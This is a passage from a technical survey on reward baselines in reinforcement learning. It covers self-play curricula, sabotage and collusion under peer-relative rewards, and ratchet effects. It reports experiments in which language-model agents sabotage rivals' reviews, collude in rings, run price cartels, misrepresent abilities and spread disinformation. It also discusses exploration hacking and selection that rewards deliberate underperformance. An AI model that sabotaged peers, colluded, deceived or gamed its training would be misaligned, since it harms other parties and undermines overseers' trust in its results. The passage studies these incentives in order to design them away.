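An older method, from *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), needs only two agents. The first, Alice, sets a task for the second, Bob, by acting first. Bob must either reach the state where Alice stopped or return from there to where she started. Alice's reward is how much longer Bob takes than she does, and Bob's reward falls with the time he takes. Alice therefore does best with tasks that are quick for her and slow for Bob.

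In a hallway with 25 positions, Alice at first moved at random and set easy tasks. As Bob improved, she stopped farther away. When she kept moving at random instead, the tasks helped Bob at the start but later held him back, because he never had to practise long trips.

Alice's own performance limits the tasks she can set, which gives some protection against impossible ones. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes a version in which Alice moves a robot into a final state, the system resets the robot, and Bob has to reach the same state from the same starting point. Alice earns a reward when Bob fails, but the state is reachable because she has already reached it, and Bob can learn from her actions after a failure. A designer can add a penalty for goals that are too complex or otherwise undesirable.

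The method stalls if Alice falls behind, much as PAIRED stalls with a weak antagonist. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports runs in which Alice settled on a small set of stopping points and Bob then learned to return from all of them quickly. Alice's reward dropped to zero at every point she still visited. Nothing in her rewards indicated that a different stopping point would be better, so she kept using the same ones.

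### Language models that set tasks for each other

The same reward schemes can be used when one language model writes problems for another, but it is harder to know whether a task is sound. Alice shows that a position is reachable by going there, whereas a model that answers its own question hasn't shown that the answer is right. Some tasks avoid this difficulty. For example, if the task is to predict a program's output, running the program gives the correct answer.

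A question can also be hard because it is unclear. Suppose a question has two equally natural readings, and the answer key follows one of them. A solver that understands the subject perfectly but has to guess the reading will be right half the time. This gives the question a learnability score of 0.25, the highest possible, so training on that score would reward the task-setter for writing ambiguous questions. The solver could improve on them only by learning which readings the task-setter tends to prefer.

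Comparing two solvers removes the reward for ambiguity as long as both are equally unsure which reading of the problem is right. The ambiguity is then equally hard for both, so the expected gap between their average scores is zero. Using the stronger solver's best attempt instead of its average would bring the reward back, because more attempts give it more chances to guess the right reading.

If the task-setter and the stronger solver train together, they can also learn a private convention about which reading of an ambiguous question counts. The stronger solver then scores 1 and the weaker one 0.5, and the task-setter gets a reward of 0.5 for a question that tests only knowledge of the convention. A stronger solver with fixed parameters can't adapt to the task-setter, though the task-setter can still learn to favour readings that this solver tends to choose. A fixed solver also stops being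 useful once the weaker one has caught up with it.

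## Will agents harm their peers or hold back together to lower the reference?

Robot A learned to block the shared belt because blocking lowered B's reward more than A's. In a larger group, whether sabotage benefits an agent also depends on how many peers one action can affect and on what fraction of the peers' average reward the designer subtracts from the agent's own.

### When sabotage pays

If the designer subtracts only a fraction $w$ of the peer average, an act that costs the agent $c$ and one peer $h$ pays when

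$$\frac{wh}{n-1}>c.$$

An act that costs every peer $h$ pays when $wh>c$. The table uses $c=1$, $h=3$ and $w=1$.

| Number of agents | Gain from harming one peer | Gain from harming every peer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | −0.4 | 2 |

A large group therefore protects its members from targeted sabotage, but not from an agent that jams a radio channel they all use. It also doesn't help when an agent can sabotage a rival without losing any reward itself, for example by marking down the rival's work. Then $c$ is zero, and any positive weight makes the sabotage worthwhile.

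The other peers benefit too. In the group of six, the saboteur ends up 0.4 worse off, but each of the four bystanders gains 0.8, because the victim's loss of 3 and the saboteur's loss of 1 both lower the bystanders' reference. Each agent therefore does better if another agent commits the sabotage. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) describes the same side effect in single-prize contests, where sabotaging one rival also improves everyone else's chances.

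The same condition covers refusing to help. Suppose sharing a tool earns an agent 1 and a peer 3. An agent maximizing raw reward shares the tool. If it refuses, it gives up 1 and denies the peer 3, so the table applies unchanged. With two agents, refusing raises the agent's relative reward by 2. If sharing earns the helper nothing, it refuses at any positive weight.

A payment can sometimes make sharing worthwhile for both agents. In a group of three, sharing the tool lowers the helper's relative reward by 0.5. If the peer also gives the helper 1 of its reward, both end up with relative rewards 1 higher than before the exchange, while that of the third agent, which did nothing, falls by 2. With only two agents, no payment can work, because one agent's relative gain is always the other's loss.

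Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, trained agents to make such payments, using the agents' own rewards rather than relative ones. In their Escape Room game, an agent receives a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while other agents pull a lever, and every movement carries a penalty of 1. Agents that learned independently never earned a positive reward. Agents that also learned how much reward to give each other reliably reached the best outcome. Each agent adjusted what it gave by calculating the effect on the recipient's next update, because an ordinary "give reward" action would be hard to learn when the recipient's behaviour changes only after later updates.

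### Sabotage among people

Economists have studied sabotage mostly in tournaments, where rank determines pay. In Edward Lazear's 1989 theory of pay and workplace politics, workers choose how hard to work and how much to harm their rivals. A wider gap between the prizes encourages both, so an employer whose workers can harm each other should narrow the gap, even though they will then work less hard. The designer's choice is easier with a peer average, because lowering $w$ weakens the incentive to sabotage while leaving the weight on the agent's own reward at 1.

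Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, tested a form of sabotage that costs nothing. According to their 2007 working paper, 160 students in sessions of eight spent half an hour printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each student then counted the envelopes in every other student's box and rated the quality of one from each box on a scale from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. For an impartial measure, the experimenters hired a US Postal Service letter carrier to count and rate all the envelopes again.

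Students earned \$1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournaments, the most productive student also received a \$25 bonus. In some sessions only the supervisor's assessment counted towards pay, and in others the students' assessments of each other counted too.

When peers' assessments counted in a tournament, students credited each other with, on average, about two quality-adjusted envelopes fewer than the letter carrier did. They were far more restrained than a student who cared only about money, who would have reported zero for every rival. They also underreported by nearly one envelope in tournaments where their ratings had no effect on pay, although that difference was only marginally significant ($p=0.09$). Under plain piece rates, their ratings were slightly generous.

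The threat of sabotage did more damage than the false ratings themselves. The bonus alone raised output by about 1.1 envelopes per student. Once peers could affect who won, output fell by about 2.5 envelopes, to below its level under piece rates. Only 60% of students in these sessions expected the others to report their output correctly, compared with 88% across all sessions, and Carpenter and colleagues concluded that people worked less because they expected to be cheated. A learning agent could also come to work less, even if it has no expectations about its peers. If its peers make its reward low whatever it does, good work no longer raises the reward, and the gradient towards good work shrinks.

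In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory study of repeated contests, Harbring and Irlenbusch found that both effort and sabotage rose with the gap between prizes, as Lazear's theory predicts. They also found that people sabotaged each other less when the instructions used the word "sabotage". A policy that learns only from numerical rewards would not respond to the word, although a language model might.

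In a field study, Riedl and colleagues analysed 38 million ratings of more than 150,000 entries on Threadless, a website that runs design contests judged by its members. Members don't enter every contest, so the same person sometimes rates as a competitor and sometimes as a neutral judge. Less skilled members overrated their own entries. As members became more skilled, they instead marked down their closest rivals and were lenient towards entries that didn't threaten them. This fits a contest with one prize, where harming an entry that would have lost anyway achieves little. But when the reference is the average of peers' rewards, reducing any peer's reward by a given amount lowers the reference equally.

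Refusals to help are harder to observe. Carpenter and colleagues cite a survey of Australian manufacturing in which workers put less effort into helping each other when promotion incentives were stronger.

### Holding back together

Agents could also lower the reference by all agreeing to do less. At $w=1$ this does not raise the group's total reward, because the relative rewards sum to zero. If both firms in the earlier two-firm market cut output from 6 to 3, each firm's profit would rise from 0 to 18, but its relative reward would stay at zero.

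With a smaller weight, the training rewards sum to $(1-w)$ times the group's total reward, so agents can again benefit from holding back together when that raises the total. At $w=0.5$, each of the two firms settles at an output of 4.8 and gets a training reward of 5.76. If both produced 3, each would get 9. A designer who lowers $w$ to discourage sabotage therefore also restores the firms' incentive to fix prices.

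Agents can gain by holding back together even at $w=1$ if effort carries a penalty that the comparison leaves out. Suppose effort $e$ adds $e$ to an agent's reward and uses energy worth $e^2/2$, which the designer subtracts after comparing the rewards. Each agent's best effort is 1, whatever the others do. Relative rewards are zero whether all agents choose 1 or all idle, but each agent loses ½ to the energy penalty when they all choose 1. If the designer subtracts the penalty before the comparison, the group no longer gains from idling, because each agent's energy saving also raises its peers' references.

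*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) found this kind of restraint among fruit pickers. The farm first paid workers according to how much they picked relative to the average, so anyone who worked harder lowered the others' pay. It later switched to piece rates, under which one worker's output no longer affected another's pay. The average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates.

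In the energy example, a worker who values each colleague's pay at a fraction $a$ of their own chooses an effort of $1-a$ under the relative scheme and 1 under piece rates. For effort to be 50% higher under piece rates, $a$ would have to be one third, which is a lot of concern to have for every colleague in the field. Bandiera and colleagues found that people held back more when they worked alongside friends, and only when they could watch each other, so they ruled out pure altruism as the motive. Workers seem more likely to have held back because of an understanding they could enforce.

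Agents that learn independently have no such understanding by default. In the energy example, each agent's updates raise its own effort to 1, even though the group would do better by idling. To sustain restraint, the agents would need some way to detect extra effort and respond to it in later rounds, and they would have to learn to use it.

### Coalitions against outsiders

A smaller coalition has more to gain than the whole group. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ agents pursue their joint relative reward. At $w=1$ this equals

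$$\sum_{i\in K}D_i=\frac{k(n-k)}{n-1}\,\big(\bar R_{\text{in}}-\bar R_{\text{out}}\big),$$

where $K$ is the coalition and the two averages are the rewards of its members and of everyone else. The coalition gains only by increasing its lead over the outsiders. Holding back usually reduces that lead. Helping fellow members increases it, and so does harming outsiders.

For example, suppose two agents in a group of four have been sabotaging each other, each giving up 1 unit of reward to reduce the other's by 3. If both stop, each earns 4 more. Each one's reference, the mean reward of the other three, rises by only 4/3, so each gains 2.67 relative to it, and the other two agents each lose 2.67 relative to theirs. If the group had only these two agents, stopping would gain them nothing, because each one's reference would also rise by 4.

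A coalition also makes targeted sabotage more attractive. In the group of six, the saboteur lost 0.4 by harming one peer, but an ally gains 0.8 from the same act, so a pair that adds its rewards together gains 0.4.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) proves a similar result for rank rewards. It simulates conferences in which every agent submits papers and reviews its competitors' papers, and the top 27% of papers in each research area are accepted. If a reviewer pushes a rival's paper below the cutoff, one place becomes free, but the reviewer can't choose who gets it. A lone reviewer with $q$ of the $Q$ papers that might take the place gains $q/Q$ of an acceptance on average. A ring of $k$ such reviewers that counts its acceptances together gains $kq/Q$, at the same risk of getting caught.

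In simulations with 100 agents competing for the same conference places, the gain per member of a colluding ring peaked at about 35 members, who got 84% more papers accepted, or 128% more if they also sabotaged outsiders. Larger rings gained less per member because they had fewer outsiders to take places from, but they did more damage to the conference. The total quality of the accepted papers fell by 14.8% with a ring of 50 and by 41.2% with one of 90. When rings of different sizes competed, members of rings of up to five ended up worse off than if nobody had colluded.

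### False reports

If agents supply the numbers used to compute the reference, an agent can lower it by underreporting, without interfering with anyone's work. The students who undercounted envelopes did this. The sabotage condition still applies, with $h$ as the size of the lie and $c$ as the expected penalty for it.

An agent can also misreport its own reward, which changes its peers' references. This misleads the peers only if the false report depends on their actions. If agent A always reports 3 more than it earned, its peers train with a worse baseline, which adds noise to their updates but doesn't change the expected direction. If A inflates its report only when B takes an action that is bad for A, B's training reward falls after that action, and B learns to avoid it.

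Lies can do more harm when agents pool their rewards to learn a common goal. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) studies a network of agents that exchange information to maximise the team's average reward. A single adversary that ignores the others' signals and spreads information based on falsified rewards can make the whole network maximise the adversary's objective.

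In *PIMbot* (2023), Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues attacked the payments that agents make in the Escape Room. One robot sent its peers a large constant reward whatever they did, and the team's task completion rate dropped sharply. Nikkhoo and colleagues attributed this to the constant swamping all other rewards and so making the recipients' gradient zero, which can't be quite right. In episodes of fixed length, a constant reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged and only adds noise, which an ordinary baseline would remove. But an agent that leaves through the door ends the episode, so a payment at every step also rewards it for staying inside, an incentive that no admissible baseline would remove.

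The researchers programmed this attack, so it shows what a false reward can do but not that agents learn to send one. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes closer to learned deception. It trains a cooperative team whose members exchange messages, then replaces one member with an agent that learns to maximise its own reward while the others' policies stay fixed. If rewards come from a limited pool, this agent can get more of them by sending false information about its state and observations. Scarcity is enough to create this incentive, even though the agent's objective doesn't compare its reward with its peers' rewards.

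### Choosing whom to be compared with

An agent may also be able to choose its comparison group. Suppose a robot can earn 6 in a hall where its peers average 7, or 4 in a hall where they average 2. Its relative reward is −1 in the first and +2 in the second, so it learns to work in the second hall, where it earns less. The robot harms no peers, but its choice of hall changes the reference, so the reference is not action-independent.

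The conference simulations show how much choice can matter, although the agents there chose whom to review. With 10,000 reviewers and random assignment, a ring of 20 won 0.243% of its papers through collusion. When reviewers could bid for papers and the conference granted 30% of the bids between allies, that share rose to 71.0%. A larger pool of reviewers weakens a ring only if its members can't find each other's papers. With peer baselines, the designer can take a similar precaution by drawing the comparison group before the agents act and without regard to where they choose to work.

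### What trained agents have done

Few experiments directly test whether a peer baseline teaches agents to sabotage each other. The Pong and Dota 2 systems were trained on relative rewards, but their designers wanted each side to beat the other. Other experiments with trained agents show related harms, though their relevance depends on who was harmed and what the training rewarded.

In *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018), agents on a grid received a reward of 5 for eating food and lost 0.1 for each attack on another agent. With 225 agents, they gathered food and left each other alone. With 630, those that saw no food nearby formed groups and killed others. The rewards listed for this game don't subtract what a peer earns. An attack still increases an agent's expected reward if it raises the agent's chance of one more meal by over 2 percentage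 points, so sabotage in a crowded environment is not by itself evidence of a relative objective.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two language models of about 8 billion parameters each to win over an audience. For each product, political candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. Another language model simulated twenty people choosing between the messages, and training reinforced the one most of them preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

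In separate checks for deception and other harmful content, rates rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. The largest increase, 188.6%, was in disinformation in one model's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The other model's disinformation rate on the same task fell after training, from 7.78% to 5.53%. Some increases came with almost no competitive gain. After one form of training, the first model beat its untrained version in sales contests only 0.08 percentage points more often than chance, yet the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 to 15 of 1,024 pitches.

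The models in this experiment harmed their audience. They could not have sabotaged each other, because a message could not make its rival worse. The experiment also does not separate the effect of competition from that of seeking approval, because El and Zou did not train a comparable model on absolute ratings of single messages. Such a model might also learn to exaggerate if exaggeration pleases its raters.

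### What prompted language models have done

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models that were given instructions for the task but not trained on it. A policy trained over many rewards for beating its peers may behave differently from a model responding to a prompt that describes a competition.

In a second part of their study, Li and colleagues had language models play the conference game, with 50 agents, ten rounds and two rings of five. The prompts stated the rules and payoffs. Reviewers had the explicit option of scoring a rival's paper two levels too low, with a 1% chance of an audit and a two-round ban if caught. The table shows how often they did so.

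| Model and setting | Ring members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fixed limit on submissions | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, limit rises with past scores | 80% | 20% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, fixed limit | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, limit rises with past scores | 32% | 11% |
| DeepSeek, fixed limit, members count only their own papers | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen, fixed limit, members count only their own papers | 26% | 15% |

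The proof about rings explains part of the difference, because a member who counts the whole ring's acceptances gains more from each act. It doesn't explain the last two rows, where members had no stake in their allies' papers but 44% of the gap remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. A numerical agent that maximised the same payoff sabotaged no more inside a ring than outside it. Li and colleagues link the remainder to language models' bias towards their own group.

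*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) put language models in debates that only one side could win. When the models reviewed each other's proposals, some deliberately gave opponents bad evaluations to protect themselves. A fair judge reduced competitive behaviour, but increasing the number of agents from 4 to 10 made no significant difference. The sabotage condition predicts that targeted harm becomes less attractive in larger groups only when it requires some sacrifice from the agent, and giving a bad review requires almost none.

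Letting a model choose how to divide points measures such preferences more directly. *neuralFOMO* (2025) gave eight models four possible splits between themselves and a peer, and let them revise their choice after learning whether they were ahead or behind. Envious choices appeared only in some models and situations.

Simulated markets have produced both collusion and sabotage. In a test by Andon Labs, several models each run a vending machine at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to \$3, and that it deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers. Sending them there was sabotage in the strict sense, because it raised their costs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a later test, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-coordination schemes and then broke 11 of the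 truces across all runs, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. Hurting a rival in a shared market can also bring in its customers, so neither result shows that the models pursued a lead for its own sake.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes two further experiments, in which agents' instructions changed with experience while their parameters stayed fixed. In one, agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. In the other, a language model wrote strategic advice for two sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices.

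Rank rewards can also lead to copying. In *CSP* (2025), language models repeatedly rewrote documents to rank first in search results. Over 30 rounds, their documents grew more alike and declined slightly in quality. In one setting, the documents grew even more alike with a different model. Copying a winner reduces the variety that competition might have produced, though it doesn't directly harm the winner's document or the reader.

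Harmful behaviour doesn't always improve an agent's rank. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for karma, the points Reddit users give to posts, and each had information about the others' standings. The three agents that chose harmful content least often took the top three places. The two that chose it most often, in 87.5% and 91.7% of their picks, came last, and moderators removed at least a quarter of their posts. Nine of the ten agents would have earned more karma without their harmful picks. Here $c$ was large because moderators enforced the rules.

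### Removing the incentive, and what it costs

To prevent false reports, the designer can compute the reference from rewards that the environment measures, but there may be no independent measurement for work that only peers can judge. The designer can also discard the highest and lowest reports before averaging. In Li and colleagues' simulations, this removed only 31% of a colluding ring's advantage in pools of 50 reviewers. Neither method prevents an agent from actually lowering a peer's reward.

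Running the compared agents in separate copies of the environment prevents them from harming one another. If the simulator also repeats the same random events in every copy, the comparison removes as much common noise as it would in a shared environment. This requires more simulation, because every copy must include the whole team if the task needs one. Outside a simulator, a designer can rarely repeat the same random events.

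Freezing the comparison agents' policies does not by itself prevent sabotage. Robot B still loses 3 when A blocks it on the shared belt, even if B's policy is frozen. Freezing only stops A from influencing what B learns, which prevents some long-term collusion. Running the frozen agents in separate copies of the environment helps against sabotage, but as the learning agent improves, they may encounter different situations than it does and share less of its luck. A comparison robot that acts at random in the same environment is no safer, because A can block it too.

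If the designer compares each agent with one of its $n-1$ peers, drawn at random after the episode, the agent can't pick a weak comparison group or know which peer to target. It still has an incentive to harm peers, because a harm of $h$ to any one of them lowers the expected reference by $h/(n-1)$, the same as with the full average. The random draw also adds noise. Drawing from a larger population dilutes the harm, as long as the agent can't reach everyone in it.

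A lower weight $w$ makes each act of sabotage less rewarding. With $c=1$ and an act that harms every peer by 3, the designer must keep $w$ at or below one third. For the five agents with common noise of variance 9 and private noise of variance 1, the variance is then

$$\Big(\frac23\Big)^2\times9+1+\Big(\frac13\Big)^2\times\frac14=5.03.$$

This is about half of what it would be without the subtraction, but four times the 1.24 that the best weight achieves. The designer also has to know which harmful act loses an agent the least reward, and agents may discover one that loses them even less during training. Only $w=0$ is safe if agents can harm their peers without losing any reward themselves.

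Difference rewards penalize an agent for the harm it does, because sabotage lowers the team reward from which the reference is subtracted. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* illustrates this with a version of the bar problem that has 168 players and a comfortable capacity of 6 per night. The best arrangement puts 6 players on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh. If each player received an equal share of its night's value, a player on the crowded night would get almost nothing there but 0.31 by joining one of the six-player nights. That move would lower the six-player night's total value from 2.21 to 2.18, so under difference rewards the player would receive −0.03 for it and stays on the crowded night. In the experiment, groups trained on difference rewards reached the best arrangement, while those trained on equal shares did badly and got worse as they learned.

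The drawback of difference rewards is that the designer needs a team reward worth maximising and a way to estimate what would have happened without the agent. They also change the goal, because an agent that should excel at its own task is now also rewarded for its effect on the other agents' tasks.

A designer who wants to keep the comparison can instead leave the agent's influence on it out of the training objective. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a decision problem as a causal diagram. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if some path leads from its action through that variable to its reward. For an agent trained on $R_i-C$, one such path runs through the peers' rewards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training the agent only on the effects its action has on its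 reward through other paths.

For a peer baseline, this means calculating $C$ as it would have been if the agent had taken some default action. Suppose robot A's default is to gather. B would then have earned 3, so A's training reward is $3-3=0$ for gathering and $2-3=-1$ for blocking, and A learns to gather. Marking $C$ as a constant in the code would not have the same effect, because the observed $C$ would still fall whenever A blocks.

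The calculation needs a model of how peers would have done under the default action, and if the model's errors depend on the agent's actions, the agent can learn to exploit them. Even a perfect model removes only the reward for hurting B, and A's objective still gives no weight to B's reward. If blocking the belt earned A 4 instead of 2, A would block it under this objective, whereas a difference reward based on the two robots' total would still teach it to gather.

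## Can an agent game a reference built from its own past or from a learned estimate?

An agent that competes with its own past has no peers to sabotage, but it can still affect the reference because its current results become part of the standard it faces later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, describes how a Soviet factory that met its plan target received a higher target for later years, which weakened its manager's incentive to do well. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled how a manager weighs the reward for good results now against tougher targets later, over many periods.

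People also respond to this incentive in the laboratory. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed substantial ratchet effects, which nearly disappeared when they introduced labour market competition.

### A running average of past rewards

Suppose the reference $b_t$ is a running average that moves by a share $\alpha$ of each surprise:

$$b_{t+1}=b_t+\alpha(R_t-b_t).$$

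The agent trains on the discounted sum of $R_t-b_t$ over an endless horizon. One extra unit of reward raises the next reference by $\alpha$, the one after that by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and so on. After subtracting these later losses, the agent keeps the fraction

$$1-\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\alpha(1-\alpha)^{k-1}=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\alpha\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, this is about 9%. A slower average with $\alpha=0.01$ leaves about half.

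Because the fraction is the same at every step, the return shrinks by a single factor, apart from a constant that depends on the starting reference, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The noise shrinks by the same factor, so a higher learning rate makes up for the shrinkage.

However, costs that the designer leaves out of the reference do not shrink. In the earlier example, effort $e$ adds $e$ to the reward and uses energy worth $e^2/2$. If the designer subtracts the energy cost after the comparison, the agent's best effort falls from 1 to 0.09, and the net benefit per step falls from 0.5 to less than 0.09. If the designer instead subtracts the cost before computing the average, the best effort returns to 1, because the cost then shrinks along with the reward.

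A finite horizon also makes the agent favor late rewards, because they raise fewer later references. Without discounting, a reward earned with $k$ steps left keeps $(1-\alpha)^k$ of its value. In a ten-step episode with $\alpha=0.1$, that is 39% on the first step and 100% on the last, so the agent would rather earn 1 at the end than 2 at the start. If all episodes have the same length, the designer can prevent this by updating the reference only between episodes.

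### Rewards for new records

Rewarding an agent for each new personal record can do more damage than subtracting a running average. If two agents start with a reference of zero, one that scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 sets ten records, while one that scores 10 on all ten steps sets only one.

| What the agent is paid for | Climbs from 1 to 10 | Scores 10 every time |
|---|---|---|
| Its score | 55 | 100 |
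| Its score minus a running average ($\alpha=0.1$) | 41.4 | 65.1 |
| Each new record, at 1 apiece | 10 | 1 |
| The amount by which its record rises | 10 | 10 |

If an agent gets a fixed reward each time it breaks its own record, one that scores 10 right away gets a tenth as much reward as one that reaches 10 in ten steps. An agent that could already score 10 would therefore learn to hold back and break its record in small steps.

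Making the reward equal to the size of each improvement removes this incentive. The rewards then add up to the final record minus the starting one, however many steps the agent takes, and with discounting the agent earns more by reaching the final record sooner. Repeating a good result still earns nothing, so this reward suits a search for one good solution better than a task in which performance at every step matters.

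*Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) trains an agent against its own recent results on a packing problem. The agent tries to fit a set of items into the smallest possible box, and its result is 1 if the box is as small as an ideal cube or square. The threshold is a percentile of the last 250 results. A result above the threshold gets +1 and one below it gets −1. A result equal to the threshold gets +1 or −1 at random, unless it is a perfect 1, which always gets +1. Laterre and colleagues explained that if ties always got +1, the agent could stay at its current level and still get the full reward.

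This resembles the payment per record, because beating the standard by a little earns as much as beating it by a lot. However, each packing problem is a separate episode, so the return for a poor result doesn't include the benefit of a lower threshold on later problems. The agent therefore has no reason to improve slowly. If one return covered many problems, an agent that improved a little each time would always earn +1, while one that repeated the same imperfect result would average zero.

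The threshold changes the goal within a single problem. If the threshold is 0.9, a certain result of 0.89 gets a reward of −1, while a coin flip between 0.95 and 0.5 gets an average reward of zero. The agent therefore learns to gamble, even though the gamble has a lower mean result. This may be acceptable when only the best solution found matters.

Laterre and colleagues found that on problems with ten items, all three thresholds they tested beat training on the plain result, and the agent learned best with the 75th percentile. On problems with 20, 30 or 50 items, the 50th percentile gave the best final performance. They suggested that without ranking, the agent had trouble distinguishing a perfect 1.0 from the next-best 0.96. Some of the gain may therefore come from widening that gap rather than from the moving standard.

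A hard problem can also produce a low result even if the agent packs well. Laterre and colleagues had the agent attempt each problem several times, much as in group baselines, but saw no further improvement because their problems were about equally difficult.

### Reward centering

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, subtracted a running average from the rewards in tasks that never end, which is the case where the ratchet leaves the ranking of policies alone. They wanted to make values easier to learn. With average reward $\bar r$, the value of every state contains the same large term:

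$$V(s)=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}+\text{(relative value of }s)+\text{(small error)}.$$

For example, suppose an agent cycles through three states and earns 3 once per cycle. At $\gamma=0.99$, the three values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the average reward of 1 from every reward changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. The differences between states stay the same, but a network no longer has to learn a shared offset of 100 first.

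In a task where the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a limited number of servers, the typical size of the learned values fell from 267.91 to 0.42 at this discount factor. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards substantially changed how the ordinary method learned, but hardly affected the centered one. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) later tested centering on simulated robots and Atari games, and lists average improvements in reward rate from about 9% to 158%.

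Naik and colleagues' method avoids even the uniform shrinkage in the ratchet calculation. It predicts future reward from the state, which doesn't include the running average, so the prediction doesn't penalize an action for raising later references.

The running average can be wrong if the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. In one test, the evaluated policy earned 0.25 per step, but the policy that collected the data visited better states, so the average settled near 0.5. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.25 shifts every value by 25. Naik and colleagues corrected most of this by updating the average with the critic's prediction error instead of the raw reward.

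Centering can also change the objective in tasks that end. Suppose an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal, so a 5-step route has a return of −5 and a 20-step route has a return of −20. The average reward is −1. Subtracting it makes every reward zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter route. The agent can't change the average within the episode, but it controls how many times the average is subtracted. Subtracting one forecast from the whole return, as an ordinary state-value baseline does, avoids this problem.

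### When the reference changes only between updates

Suppose a robot trains on batches of episodes, and the baseline for each batch is the average return of the previous one. If the robot does badly in one batch, the baseline for the next batch falls and its advantages there rise. The robot might therefore seem able to learn to alternate between bad and good batches.

An ordinary policy-gradient update doesn't teach an agent to perform badly now to lower its later baseline, because no update connects the bad actions with the benefit that follows. The update after a bad batch multiplies the scores of that batch's actions by that batch's results, which don't yet include the lower baseline. The next update includes the lower baseline but multiplies it by the scores of new actions, which didn't cause it. Since the baseline doesn't depend on those new actions, its effect on the update averages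 to zero.

This protection depends on the span over which the learning process assigns credit. A process that optimises over a period containing several updates can gain by lowering the later baselines. Selection among many learners can optimise over such a period, and so can an agent that models how another agent learns. A model that reasons about its own training might also do so. *Exploration Hacking* describes a possible failure mode of reinforcement learning in which a model deliberately alters its exploration. It reports that current models can reason about doing this when given enough context but do not pursue it on their own.

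### Selection over many updates

Engineers often train several learners in parallel and copy the best ones. Suppose they rank learners by how far each has exceeded its own previous average. A learner that always earns 10 scores zero. If another holds back and earns 4 in one batch, then earns 10 in the next, it scores 6, so the engineers copy it instead. Ranking by raw return over the whole period prevents this.

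Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* whether selection can bring out incentives of this kind. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it didn't exist, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training. In their main test for reinforcement learning, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

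| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next step. The designer wants the agent to consider only its immediate reward, so the discount factor is zero and the agent should defect. An agent that holds back to lower its own reference also trades a loss now for a larger gain later, though the experiment did not test reward baselines.

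Agents trained with plain REINFORCE did defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent copying, the agents often cooperated, even though neither the rewards nor the discount factor had changed.

Selection favoured cooperation because a learner's reward also depends on its past actions. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. A cooperator that switches to defection gains 0.5 for one step and then falls behind.

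To separate possible causes, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with an outer learning rule that maximised total reward over one or more steps. The agents cooperated again, but only when the rule covered more than one step. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also failed by learning to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, without any outer loop. Its agents tended to repeat their actions, so they mostly saw the reward for cooperating after they had already cooperated. These failures occurred only with a particular starting state and an artificial first memory. Without those conditions, the agents always learned to defect.

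As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and copying after every step.

In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. The same remedy, swapping, did not noticeably reduce either effect. Krueger and colleagues thought swapping was unsuitable there because the copies drift apart, so the best behaviour in one may not be the best in another.

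### Agents that shape each other's learning

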